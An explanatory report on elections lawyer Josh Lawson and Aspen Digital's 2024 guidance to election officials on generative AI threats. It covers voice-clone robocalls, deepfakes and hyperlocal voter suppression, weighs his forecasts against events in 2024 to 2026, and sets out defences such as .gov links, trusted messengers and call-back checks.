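# Josh Lawson's guidance for election officials and governments on generative AI threats

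## Who is Josh Lawson, and what was he preparing election officials for?

Josh Lawson is a US elections lawyer who spent the 2024 presidential campaign preparing American institutions for the misuse of artificial intelligence in elections. He did so as head of the AI Elections Initiative at Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, a non-profit that brings together people from government, business and civil society. The Initiative briefed state election officials and set up an advisory council, which in June 2024 published three non-binding checklists for election offices, technology companies, news media and civic groups.

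Lawson was preparing election officials for threats from generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. This software makes it cheap to produce deepfakes, which are synthetic or altered audio, video or images in which a real person appears to say or do something they did not. It also produces voice clones, which are synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. People lied to voters about when, where and how to vote long before these tools existed, but by 2024 it took much less money and skill to make a lie convincing.

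### From North Carolina to OpenAI

Before he took up the subject of AI, Lawson was chief elections counsel for North Carolina. The Associated Press (2019) reported that he and Kim Strach, the state elections director, worked on election security and on investigations of campaign wrongdoing. The best known of these investigations concerned the state's 9th Congressional District. According to WFAE, a North Carolina public radio station, Strach led an inquiry into absentee-ballot fraud in Bladen County, and the elections board then called a new election for the seat. Lawson did not mention this case when he set out his concerns about AI in early 2024, so any link between it and his later interest in very local interference is speculation.

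Lawson resigned as general counsel in May 2019 in response to Strach's removal. Strach was a Republican appointee, and Democrats had removed her after taking control of the board, according to WUNC's *A Conversation With Josh Lawson* (2019). He then joined Meta, the owner of Facebook, as head of electoral and emerging risk, where he led policy and product work, according to his Aspen Institute biography. The biography doesn't describe particular decisions he made there. He had also worked as an editor at the White House and as a lawyer in private practice.

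Aspen Digital made him its director of AI and democracy in time for the 2024 election year. By 2025 he had moved to OpenAI. Stanford Law School's *Josh Lawson* describes him as leading product policy work there, and the Atlantic Council's *Josh Lawson* gives his title as head of civic and strategic risk. He still held that post on 3 November 2026, the day of the midterm elections, when WPXI's *OpenAI launches election war room* (2026) quoted him on the company's Election Operations Center. The center's team was watching for misuse of OpenAI's products until officials had counted all the votes. He made his Aspen statements in 2024, in a different job, and may not hold the same views now.

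### Why officials needed outside advice

No national office runs American elections. States write most of the rules, and counties or municipalities run the polling places and count the ballots. Congress can legislate for federal contests and federal agencies can offer help, but nobody can instruct every election office to train its staff on voice clones. In John Peabody's *Preparing for the AI Election Impact*, an interview dated 1 February 2024, Lawson said that no one body sets policy because elections happen at state, county and local level. He thought the same was true of technology, where new companies kept appearing and none represented the others.

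Advice on AI therefore had to reach election officials through voluntary channels, such as the National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members are the chief election officials in most states. Aspen Digital proposed to use those channels and connect them with others. It announced the project on 5 January 2024 in *Launching the A.I. Elections Initiative* (2024), after interviews with more than 60 experts in technology companies, election administration, media, civil society and universities. The election-law scholar Rick Hasen named Lawson as the project's leader three days later in *Aspen Launches New Initiative on AI and Elections* (2024).

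The first problem listed in the launch announcement was "siloed expertise". The people who ran elections, the people who built AI systems and platforms, and the people who reported on both had different incentives and did not talk to each other enough. A county clerk might know which false rumour would keep voters at home but have no contact at the platform carrying it, while an AI company's policy team might have the contacts but not know about the rumour. Aspen Digital also warned that some platforms had cut the staff who police harmful content, that detecting deepfakes was getting harder, and that comprehensive federal regulation was unlikely before the vote.

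The diagnosis that people needed to be brought together is plausible, but it suited Aspen, whose business is convening people. The announcement did not report how many of the 60 experts raised each problem, so it is unclear how widely they shared the view about silos.

For the first quarter, Aspen Digital therefore planned a January meeting of civil society groups with the Knight Foundation, February briefings for state election officials with the secretaries of state, and a March conference with the Institute of Global Politics at Columbia University. Lawson also moderated a public online session on 1 May, the Aspen Institute's *Data, Democracy, and Decisions* (2024). He said its purpose was to separate serious risks from distractions, which officials had no time to pursue. He hoped voters would eventually treat deepfakes like spam, as a nuisance rather than a cause for alarm, but he told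 Peabody that this would take time.

### The New Hampshire robocall

On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2024, sixteen days after the launch and two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of phones in the state received a robocall, an automated call that plays a recorded or synthetic message to many people. The voice sounded like President Joe Biden's but was a clone.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, later printed the full text of the message in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). The message accused Republicans of trying to draw Democratic and nonpartisan voters into the Republican primary, used the word "malarkey", which Biden often uses, and urged people to save their vote for the general election. "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday," the voice told them. This was false, since people who vote in a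 primary can still vote in November.

The lie was harder to deal with because Biden's name was not on the ballot. He had declined to file in the state, and his supporters were running a write-in campaign, according to NHPR's *NH authorities investigating robocall that uses artificially created Biden voice* (2024). Anyone who wanted to vote for him had to turn out and write in his name. A voter who half understood this could easily have believed that the president wanted supporters to sit the primary out.

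The caller ID was also false, showing a number that belonged to the household of Kathleen Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party and treasurer of a group promoting the write-in effort. The recording told people to call that number if they wanted no more calls. Sullivan had turned her phone off for dinner. News21 reported that when she looked at it again, she found a series of calls from unknown numbers, called one back, and reached a woman who said Joe Biden had just called her.

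Nomorobo, a call-monitoring service, estimated that there were between 5,000 and 25,000 calls, the range that state investigators gave in the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024). The company whose equipment placed the calls later gave the FCC a firmer figure of 9,581 calls dialled by 7:12 that evening. It is unknown how many people listened to the end or how many stayed at home because of the call.

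The state attorney general's office responded the next day, before the polls opened. It told voters to disregard the message, explained that they could vote in both elections, and asked recipients to send in details of the call (New Hampshire Department of Justice, *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit*, 2024).

Finding the people responsible took longer. By 6 February investigators had traced the calls to Life Corporation, a Texas company, and to Walter Monk. They had help from the FCC, a task force of state attorneys general, and a telephone-industry group that traces calls. This system for tracing calls already existed because of ordinary illegal robocalls. Investigators would not have had such a well-practised response to a fake spreading through private text messages or a closed chat group, so the speed of this investigation is a poor guide to other cases.

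The company had only carried the message. Later in February, a New Orleans magician, Paul Carpenter, told NBC News that he had made the audio (*A magician says a Democratic operative paid him*, 2024). He said that the recording cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make, and that Steve Kramer, a Democratic political consultant, had commissioned it for $150. Kramer soon confirmed his part, and he told The Washington Post that the recording took under 30 minutes. He had recently worked for Dean Phillips, a congressman challenging Biden for the nomination. NBC News saw no evidence that the Phillips campaign had directed the call, and Phillips denounced it.

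Kramer said he had meant to alert the country to the danger of AI and the slow pace of regulation, and had planned to keep quiet until after the South Carolina primary (Fortune, 2024). But Carpenter told NBC News that Kramer had asked him to delete their emails once the story broke. The New Hampshire Department of Justice announced state charges against Kramer in May in *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024). A federal fine and a trial followed.

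The $1 figure comes from Carpenter and covers only the voice. Kramer also needed a list of likely Democratic voters and a firm able to dial thousands of them in an hour, both of which political consultants had been buying for years. AI supplied a passable imitation of the president's voice at almost no cost and a day's notice. The attack was awkward for election offices because it touched no voting machine or voter roll, so their technical defences could not have stopped it.

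### Who wrote the guidance, and who paid for it

Aspen Digital credits the checklists to the advisory council as a whole. Lawson led the Initiative that housed the council, so he helped shape the agenda, but the wording is not his alone. He gives his own views in interviews such as the one with Peabody. The launch announcement was issued in the organisation's name.

Three people chaired the council: Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former White House science adviser; Klon Kitchen, a national security and technology analyst; and Kim Wyman, a former secretary of state of Washington. Aspen Digital listed 33 other members. Six worked for companies with a direct stake in the advice: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, TikTok and Hugging Face. Civil rights lawyers, academics and critics of the industry such as Gary Marcus were also members. Former officials and election specialists took part,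 but the list includes no serving state or local election official, even though the council was advising election offices.

The money came from foundations and individuals. Aspen Digital named eight funders:

- Arjun Gupta
- the David and Lucile Packard Foundation
- Laura and Gary M. Lauder
- the MacArthur Foundation
- the Margot and Thomas Pritzker Family Foundation
- the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation
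- the Skoll Foundation
- Stand Together

None of them is an AI company. But Gupta and staff of the Packard Foundation, the McGovern Foundation and Stand Together sat on the council, so half the funders were represented on it.

Lawson's position raises a similar question. He had worked for Meta before advising on what platforms should do, and he later joined OpenAI, whose global elections staff had a place on his council. In May 2026 OpenAI was briefing the same association of secretaries of state that Aspen had worked with, and endorsing two federal bills on AI and elections, according to Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026). None of this is evidence that any company softened the guidance, and Aspen Digital had criticised platforms for cutting safety staff on the day it launched. The conflict of interest matters much more for what the checklists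 asked of technology companies than for what they asked of a county election office.

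## Which AI threats did he rank highest, and was he right?

Lawson worried most about small, local deceptions and least about spectacular ones. In two interviews in early 2024, he argued that reporters would quickly check a fake of a presidential candidate, whereas a fake in a mayor's race, or a false message sent to a few hundred phones, might go unchallenged. Elections since then have mostly supported his view of presidential fakes. His view of local deception is harder to test. People did send voters false local messages, but nothing in the documented cases suggests that the senders needed AI.

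### The threats he named

Lawson never numbered his concerns, so their order has to be inferred from his emphasis. He was clearest in a February 2024 NPR report, WYSU's *AI fakes raise election risks as lawmakers and tech companies scramble*, where he said the concern was "your local mayor's race", not "the big, bad deepfake of somebody at the top of the ticket". He expected the national press to verify a deepfake of a top candidate, but a mayor's race might have no local journalist left to do the checking. He told Peabody that a local candidate might also struggle to correct the record before the vote.

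He also ranked hyperlocal voter suppression near the top. This means false messages about voting rules or conditions, aimed at one precinct, neighbourhood or small group to keep people from voting. Lawson said that channels such as text messages avoid most detection. He didn't explain why, but a text or phone call reaches only its recipient, so the reporters, researchers and platform staff who look for false posts on public pages don't come across it and can't correct it.

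He also told Peabody that small changes in turnout in key places often decide even the biggest contests. Suppose, for illustration, that one recipient in 50 believes a false message and stays home. The sender would have to reach half a million of one side's voters to remove 10,000 votes in a close state, and somebody would almost certainly report it. Removing 100 votes in a close town election would require reaching only 5,000, the lowest estimate for the New Hampshire robocall. This kind of suppression is therefore a greater danger to small contests than to the large ones Lawson was describing.

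He also expected propagandists to use AI to translate tailored messages for people who don't speak English, including into languages most propagandists couldn't work in before. He thought it highly likely that they would set up decoy news sites and "flood the zone" with misleading content during a crisis, such as violent unrest or a dispute over the result. He doubted that reliable tools for spotting fakes would arrive before the election, so newsrooms would have no quick way to sort through the content.

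In the biggest races, he was more concerned about the liar's dividend, the advantage a public figure gains by dismissing real evidence as fake once people know convincing fakes exist. A candidate caught on tape can claim AI made the tape. Lawson said voters who can't tell who is right may then rely on instinct instead of credible reporting, which weakens accountability.

Lawson's emphasis differed slightly from that of his employer, Aspen Digital. After a meeting with researchers and civil society groups in January 2024, Aspen Digital settled on three areas of concern: hyperlocal voter suppression, influence operations in many languages, and deepfakes of public figures. Lawson thought deepfakes of the best-known public figures were the least likely to go unchecked.

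### His forecast about phone calls

Lawson also made a checkable forecast, telling NPR that real-time synthetic audio conversations would be possible "likely before the election itself". Someone could then have an AI call voters in different languages, sound like a real person, and give them false information about their polling places. Unlike a robocall, the AI could answer a sceptical voter's questions.

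He was right about the timing. In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a model that could hold a fluent spoken conversation. On 1 October, five weeks before the election, it gave outside developers a tool for building such conversations into their own products. The tool offered only preset voices, but Lawson's scenario didn't require cloning a particular person's voice, only using one that sounded human.

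By November 2026, campaigns were using generative AI to talk with voters, according to *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026), an article for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. Bayar warned that voters might receive false information, or promises that the campaign didn't endorse. Those would be mistakes by real campaigns, and there appears to be no well-documented case of anyone using conversational AI to send American voters to the wrong polling place.

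The difficulty of reaching voters may be part of the reason. *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, cites research by Chen and colleagues. They found that AI was as persuasive as people when the audience had to pay attention, but that traditional campaign methods were much easier to scale. An AI phone call, for example, can mislead a voter only if they answer an unknown number and stay on the line.

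### What happened in 2024

Lawson's colleagues Latkowski and Schiller wrote Aspen Digital's review of the year, *The First AI Elections*. They concluded that the worst cases had not happened, at least not at scale, and described the incidents they listed, including the New Hampshire robocall, as isolated. They also cited other researchers' findings that half of AI deepfakes were not deceptive, that deceptive content could thrive without AI, and that demand for misinformation mattered more than supply.

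Latkowski and Schiller described one sizable covert operation, in which a Russian-backed campaign used software called Meliorator to create fake online personas that looked like US citizens. Some of these accounts had more than 100,000 followers, but follower counts measure potential reach and aren't evidence that the accounts changed anyone's vote.

The strongest challenge to Lawson's view of big races came from Slovakia. Days before the 2023 election, fake audio spread online in which a candidate seemed to discuss rigging votes and raising the cost of beer. His pro-Western party lost to one led by a pro-Russian politician. Latkowski and Schiller wrote that he lost because of the recording, but they gave no evidence for this. Dan Weiner of the Brennan Center told NPR only that there was "a plausible case" that it had affected the outcome. Slovakia has a national press, but there was little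 time left to debunk the fake. Lawson mentioned the shortage of time only for local candidates, but it can matter in a race of any size.

The R Street Institute, a think tank sceptical of new limits on political speech, also found that AI had played a minor role. Its *AI and the 2024 Election Part III* reported no evidence of a widespread effect on results. It noted that the share of voters who thought the election was well run rose from 59 per cent in 2020 to 88 per cent in 2024. But it acknowledged that this came largely from renewed confidence among Republicans who had supported Donald Trump, so the increase is weak evidence about the effect of deepfakes.

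R Street's distinction between lies about candidates and lies about the voting process is more useful. In August 2024, Trump posted fake images of Taylor Swift and her fans endorsing him. Online users and reporters challenged the images, and Swift later endorsed Kamala Harris. Rival campaigns always have a motive to expose such fakes, but a county elections board has no campaign working on its behalf. When a video appeared to show a worker destroying ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, the board and the local police had to rebut it themselves. R Street calls the video a deepfake, although someone could have staged the scene without AI, using a camera and printed paper. The distinction supports Lawson's ranking better than his own reasoning does, because often only the office that runs polling places will contest a lie about them.

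### Were the warnings exaggerated?

Simon and Altay argue that influential people greatly overstated the danger. One example they quote is a remark from a 2024 Aspen Digital event that "anybody who's not worried [was] not paying attention". They don't name the speaker, and nothing links the remark to Lawson, whose published comments were milder.

They argue against the fear of flooding. For flooding to work, AI would have to increase the production of false content more than that of reliable content, and people would have to see the false content and be persuaded by it. They think most of it would go unseen, because voters already receive more messages than they can read. Most people also follow politics through a few sources they trust, so more false material on obscure sites would change little.

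They also cite extensive research showing that votes are hard to change. Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections and found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose, then found zero again in nine more experiments of their own. Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal impact.

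This is strong evidence against the idea that fake ads will swing a presidential election, which was never Lawson's main concern. It has less bearing on hyperlocal voter suppression. Simon and Altay write that mass persuasion usually fails when a message conflicts with people's incentives and preferences, but a false notice that a polling place has moved doesn't need to change anyone's opinion. People follow it because they already want to vote. The Aggarwal experiment also detected small effects on turnout, which matter most in small contests.

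Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more influence where little other information circulates. A local race that no reporters cover fits that description. But they see no reason why AI-made falsehoods would work better there than other falsehoods. This is a good objection to Lawson's emphasis on AI, and events in Georgia in 2026 supported it.

### Deepfakes in 2025 and 2026

The fakes that attracted the most attention after 2024 were in prominent races, and many came openly from campaigns. Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) described several from the autumn of 2025. In Virginia, a candidate staged a debate with a deepfake of state senator Ghazala Hashmi after she declined to debate him. In New York, Andrew Cuomo briefly posted a deepfake ad that used racist stereotypes against Zohran Mamdani, who won the mayoral election. A case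 in Utah was closer to Lawson's concerns. Someone posted an AI-generated image of false results before the polls closed, and the lieutenant governor warned voters about it.

AI-generated attack ads were "everywhere" by June 2026, according to Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026). Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million by October, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. After the vote, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the total at $187 million and reported that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 per cent of the ads.

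James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, was one of the most frequent targets. According to The American Prospect, the Senate Republicans' campaign committee released a deepfake of him reading out his old social media posts, with a tiny "AI Generated" label in the corner. Tuquero (2026), a reporter for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, examined another online ad, with millions of views, in which Talarico appeared to wear a dress and sing.

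Talarico answered with an ad in which he walked past television sets playing the attacks and denied their claims one by one, according to Shuham (2026) in *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*. He won, and Javaid (2026) concluded in an NPR report, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, that AI ads had not moved the electorate. Republicans lost heavily across the country, so the ads' effect on any one race is hard to isolate. But Talarico's experience matches what Lawson expected at the top of the ticket. Fact-checkers examined the fakes, and the candidate had enough money to reply on air, which few candidates for mayor could do.

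### Did deepfakes become like spam?

Lawson hoped voters would come to treat deepfakes like spam, and in the NPR interview he wondered whether they would do so in time for the 2024 election. By 2026, deepfakes had at least become common enough to compare to spam.

But people can live with email spam because filters remove most of it before they see it, and voters have no such filter for deepfakes. The Brennan Center tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026) reported in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even material they had made themselves.

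Ignoring messages can also be a mistake. On election day in 2026, PolitiFact reminded voters that flooding in Florida had forced some polling places to move, in a post quoted in *Here We Go Again* (Charles, 2026). A voter who treats every text about a changed polling place as spam will miss the true ones. Lawson's comparison therefore works much better for attack ads than for information about how to vote.

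The same habit of doubt can increase the liar's dividend. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. It found that people were good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. Lawson warned in 2024 against letting healthy scepticism grow into a broad distrust of facts.

Adam Rose, a fellow at the Starling Lab for Data Integrity, gave The American Prospect several examples of people dismissing real evidence as fake. One involved genuine videos of Alex Pretti confronting immigration officers in Minneapolis days before a fatal encounter with them. In January 2026, a White House account gave people a reason to doubt official images by posting an altered photograph of a protester. These examples show that the problem exists, but neither involves a candidate escaping blame for something caught on tape, the outcome Lawson feared.

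### Local lies, other languages and crises

The closest match to Lawson's hyperlocal scenario came on 3 November 2026, the day of the midterms. Voters in Fulton County, Georgia, which includes most of Atlanta, received texts claiming that their polling places had changed. The county said it had not sent them and told voters to check the state's My Voter page or call the county office, Charles reported. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, said that "a few voters" had reported misleading texts, according to 95.5 WSB's *Brad Raffensperger warns about misleading text messages targeting voters* (2026). It is unknown how many people received the texts or whether they kept anyone from voting.

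False information in the area also appeared on signs. 95.5 WSB's *Election Day signs with wrong date appear in predominantly Black Atlanta neighborhoods* (2026) reports that a group of pastors warned about signs with the wrong election date in mostly Black neighbourhoods. A week earlier, election officials in neighbouring DeKalb County had disowned a series of signs with incorrect information, according to WSB-TV's *County says residents should not trust 'unofficial signs with incorrect information'* (2026).

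Lawson had correctly identified the kind of lie, the channel and the scale, but there is no evidence that anyone used AI. A person can write "your polling place has changed" in a few seconds, and a printer can put the wrong date on a sign. AI would help a sender who wanted hundreds of different versions, a fluent translation or a convincing voice, but nobody has shown that the people behind the Georgia messages wanted any of these. In the Philippines' 2025 midterms, too, simpler manipulations remained more widespread than AI fakes, although the fakes became more common, according to Vera Files' *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race*.

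Evidence on AI-translated propaganda in minority languages is thin, and public counts are hard to find. *Voters Confront Flood of AI Misinformation Ahead of Nov. 3 Midterms* (Padmanabhan, 2026), written for American Community Media, which works with ethnic news outlets, describes the general problem. Kevin Greene of Princeton University measured a different language problem by testing AI systems on practical questions about voting. Most answers were accurate about 92 to 95 per cent of the time, but accuracy was consistently lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese (reported in Bode and Groome, 2026, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*). In his early 2024 interviews, Lawson discussed people who set out to deceive and did not mention chatbots that misinform voters by mistake.

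His concern about decoy news sites came true in an altered form, with fabricated stories appearing in real news outlets instead of on fake sites. Ahmed reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 such stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. The 2026 midterms did little to test his worry that propagandists would flood the public with propaganda during a crisis. The results raised tensions within political communities but did not lead to disruptive activity, according to Open Measures' *After the Vote*.

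### Why are there so few local cases?

Few documented cases fit Lawson's highest-ranked threats. Perhaps few people tried, perhaps preparation worked, or perhaps most attempts went unseen.

Preparation is the least convincing explanation for an absence of reports. A prepared county will publicly deny a false text, as Fulton County did, so good preparation should produce reports of lies that officials caught and corrected. Preparation was also uneven: more than a dozen members of Congress said they had no emergency plan for election deepfakes, according to NOTUS's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere, and Many Campaigns Aren't Prepared*, although that concerns campaigns, not election offices. R Street gave some of the credit for 2024 to AI companies' restrictions on their tools, which could have stopped some attempts before they began. But the Brennan Center found significant flaws in those safeguards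 in October 2026.

Poor detection is more plausible. A voter who believes a false text has no reason to report it, and one who recognises the lie may just delete it. Even when someone reports a text, the wording rarely reveals whether a person or a machine wrote it. The Wesleyan Media Project called its own count "almost certainly" too low because AI use is difficult to detect, even though it was counting public advertisements. Cooperation between the federal government, the states and technology companies also weakened before the midterms, according to *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026), so officials may have become less likely to notice the same message circulating in several places.

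A large secret campaign of false texts is unlikely, because if it had misdirected tens of thousands of voters, many would have turned up at the wrong polling places and poll workers would have noticed. But a message that persuaded a hundred people in one town to stay at home might leave no trace, even if it decided a council seat. Such small attempts may have been rare, since lies are so easy to write without AI, but the available evidence can't rule them out.

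## What did the guidance tell election offices to do?

Aspen Digital advised election offices to make the real voting rules easy to find and check, and to confirm any unusual instruction before acting on it. Hardly any of this advice depended on knowing whether AI had produced a message, because an office that hears about a false text has to correct it whether a person or AI wrote it.

The advice came in two stages. On 8 February 2024, Aspen Digital briefed the National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS) at its winter conference in Washington. Latkowski (2024), in *Inaugural A.I. Elections Newsletter*, put the audience at about 250. In June, the advisory council released three checklists on hyperlocal voter suppression, influence operations in minority languages, and deepfakes of public figures. Together they contained eleven recommendations for election administrators.

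### Getting the real rules out first

Six of the eleven recommendations are in Aspen Digital's *Hyperlocal Voter Suppression*, and they start with steps to take well before any false message appears. The council wanted offices to publicise ID requirements, opening hours and new polling places early, and to promote early voting. It gave no reasons, but a voter who already knows where to go is harder to misdirect, and a false message on election day can't stop someone who voted the week before.

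The council also told offices to use websites ending in .gov, include a .gov link in every text to voters, and get their social media accounts verified. Anyone can buy a .com or .org address, but .gov addresses go only to verified US government organisations, according to *Gov for election offices* by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body that runs the .gov system. The link protects voters who open it and read the page, but it is a weaker safeguard than the website because someone sending a false message can include the county's real .gov address and count on people not to open it.

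The council suggested recruiting leaders from business, religious, veterans' and language-minority groups to pass on official information to voters who would rather trust someone they know. Some states were already doing this. In July 2023 Michigan's secretary of state described a task force of faith, business and sports leaders, Votebeat reported.

In Aspen Digital's *Language-Based Influence Operations*, the council advised offices to translate their own materials. They could use AI if they checked the quality, told readers that the translation was done by AI, and linked to an authoritative version. The quality check is the weak point, because a small office turns to AI translation when nobody on its staff reads the language well enough to check the result. The council also suggested building ties with community leaders throughout the election cycle, which would help if one of them agreed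 to read the translations.

Finally, the guidance told every office to prepare a rapid-response plan setting out who corrects a false election claim, through which channels and in what order. The council said offices should plan to alert local news, community leaders and the public, and should be able to update their websites quickly in a crisis.

### Checking instructions inside the office

The advice on internal procedures is most clearly traceable to Lawson himself. Votebeat's *How to safeguard elections against everything from AI to natural disasters* (2024) reported that he recommended call-back checks in a presentation at the NASS conference. In these checks, a worker confirms a phoned instruction by calling the supposed sender on a number already known to be genuine. Lawson gave the example of a call in a superior's voice asking for a change to precinct procedures that could break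 the chain of custody, the record of who has handled the ballots. He pointed to finance, where criminals had used AI to trick workers into transferring money on what they thought were a superior's orders.

NASS's official *Event Agenda* lists a CISA analyst and Vivian Schiller, Aspen Digital's executive director, as the speakers at the AI workshop. It doesn't list Lawson, but it was subject to change, so he may have joined them or spoken at another session.

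A call-back check works because a criminal can copy an official's voice and forge the caller ID, but can't answer the official's real phone. It fails if the worker calls a number given in the suspicious message, so staff need a printed contact list in advance.

The council made a similar recommendation in Aspen Digital's *Deepfaked Public Figures*, using the example of a phone call in which a state elections director's cloned voice gives a county administrator new procedures. It treated this as a sophisticated form of phishing, in which criminals pose as a trusted sender to get information or access. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *The ASD AI elections Security Handbook* (2024) described the same risk in email, with foreign attackers sending local offices malicious links that appear to come from state officials, in English without the mistakes that once gave such messages away.

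The council also wanted a communications playbook for fakes of election officials, such as a video showing a county election director accepting an envelope of cash. It told offices to warn local newsrooms in advance that such fakes might appear on or after election day. A warned reporter is more likely to call the office before running the video, though the office will still have trouble proving that a bribe never happened.

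### A hypothetical false notice

Suppose an image of a notice on county letterhead appears in a neighbourhood group chat at two in the afternoon on election day. According to the notice, a power failure has paused voting at Oak Street School until tomorrow. In fact, people are still voting there. The checklists cover most of what the county should do but leave each office to assign roles, so the roles here are examples.

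A pastor who has agreed to act as a trusted messenger sees the notice and phones the election office. The election director uses the staff contact list to call the chief poll worker at the school and ask whether voting has stopped. She also asks her deputy and the state office whether either of them issued the notice. She has to check before she denies it, because power failures do happen and withdrawing a denial later would make matters worse. On the call to the school, she also learns whether anyone has phoned there imitating her voice and ordered the poll workers to stop. If someone has, the poll workers should have called her back before obeying.

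Her communications officer posts a short statement on the county's .gov site that Oak Street School is open, with the closing time and the time of posting. He shares it from the county's verified accounts and texts it, with the link, to voters who signed up for alerts. He also sends it to local radio and television, the state office and the trusted messengers. The pastor can paste it into the chat where the false notice appeared, which the county can't do. Poll workers put a sign outside the school, and the director reports the notice to the messaging company and to investigators.

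The plan depends heavily on the pastor. If nobody in the private chat reports the notice, nothing else happens. It could also stall if the only employee who can update the website is out delivering supplies. Even if everything works, some voters will read the notice at two, make other plans for the evening, and miss the correction.

A widely publicised correction may tell thousands of people about a rumour that only forty had seen. US officials discussed this problem in a December 2023 exercise and favoured a softer response led by the states, according to Latkowski's summary of press reports. For Oak Street, the county could first correct the rumour in the chat, at the school and on the surrounding streets, then extend the correction if reports come in from elsewhere.

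### Why the council opposed "spot the deepfake" lessons

The council advised news media and civic groups not to teach voters to detect fakes by eye or ear. In Aspen Digital's checklist on public figures, it argued that AI was improving too quickly for people's skills to keep up, and that such lessons could overwhelm people or make them unhealthily suspicious. It preferred telling voters to disregard election content that didn't come from a real news site or an election office.

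This is good advice for claims about how to vote, because voters can look up the official answer. It is less useful for a recording of a candidate, since no office certifies what candidates have said in private.

Lawson appeared to take a different view three months earlier. In *Are we ready?* (2024), the Raleigh television station WRAL reported that he had called for a wide public effort to help people recognise AI fakes and find reliable information. The reporter was paraphrasing him, and the part about finding reliable information agrees with the checklist. Lawson also urged people in the report to get election news from trusted, established sources. He may have wanted both kinds of education, or the reporter may have compressed his point.

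The R Street Institute, by contrast, recommended that local officials educate voters about AI-generated disinformation and how to recognise it. But the experience of Barbara Byrum, a county clerk in Michigan, supports the council's position. According to Governing's *How Local Election Officials Can Prepare for the Risks of AI*, she identified a fake video of the state elections director during a training exercise because she knew his speech and hand gestures well. Few voters know an official that well, and Byrum asked what would happen if the fake were a text or email from the state's chief election lawyer.

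### Requests to technology companies

The council asked social media companies to promote reliable election sources, give officials a dedicated channel for reporting false claims, and check that their detection systems worked in every language. It also asked them to look for many variations on one message, since a lie aimed at one town may never spread widely enough to trigger systems built to catch viral posts. It asked messaging services to ban local voter suppression and consider limits on how fast new accounts could post. It asked AI companies to direct voting questions to official sources, reject requests to alter images of public figures, and watch for sudden increases in requests for many versions of a message about polling places.

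### Would a fake instruction fool anyone?

The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, tested similar scenarios with election officials in Georgia, Pennsylvania, Michigan, North Carolina and Ohio between April and July 2024. In *Preparing for Artificial Intelligence and Other Challenges to Election Administration*, Jackson, Weil and Adler (2024) reported that officials quickly dismissed the scenario of a fake secretary of state phoning to announce a major rule change. The officials said states don't announce such changes by personal call, and some said they would have checked with colleagues in a group chat before believing it.

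Other exercises went less well. Noah Praetz, who runs the consultancy The Elections Group, told Governing that trainers had played participants AI-made messages, such as a fake voicemail from a state official making an unusual request. Participants didn't begin to ask whether the voice was real until they had heard a couple of these messages.

Praetz's account is more worrying because his participants heard a fake, while the think tank's officials described how they would react to one. But people in training tend to accept whatever the trainers give them as part of the exercise, so his account may exaggerate how easily they would be fooled at work. Neither source gives the number of people fooled.

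Jackson and colleagues thought a call to temporary poll workers that imitated a lesser-known local official's voice was more likely to succeed. These workers may barely know the official's voice and have no group chat with their counterparts in other counties. The council's checklist uses the example of a county administrator, who is probably better placed to notice something wrong. An office following the advice would benefit from printing the call-back number on a card for every polling place.

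The Brennan Center's *How Election Officials Can Mitigate AI Threats to the 2024 Election* (2024) came out a month before Aspen Digital's checklists. Both cover .gov sites, verified accounts and crisis communications. The Brennan Center was more specific about security, recommending code words, multifactor authentication, and statements drafted and rehearsed in advance. It also told offices to have a direct line to the company hosting their website and to brief their local attorney. Aspen Digital's council said more about other languages. A clerk with only an afternoon would get more from the Brennan Center's list. However, a code word is a poor choice for hundreds of temporary workers, because one of them will eventually repeat it to the wrong person.

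### Do early facts and corrections work?

The best experiments concern false claims of election fraud. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) reports three of them. In the first, nearly 3,800 Americans read one of three things: an explanation of how officials secure elections, with a warning about false claims; statements from Republican judges and officials rejecting Donald Trump's claims of fraud; or unrelated material. Among those who read unrelated material, 71.8 per cent said Joe Biden was the rightful winner in 2020, compared with 75.4 per cent of those who read the security explanation and 76.1 per cent of those who read the Republican statements. Among Republicans alone, the statements raised the share from 32.5 to 43.8 per cent.

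This gives some support to the council's idea of trusted messengers. But the speakers were going against their own party's interest, unlike a pastor confirming a polling place, and their effect on belief in Biden's win was no longer detectable in later surveys. A parallel experiment in Brazil also found that both approaches raised confidence in elections, and that the security explanation was more effective.

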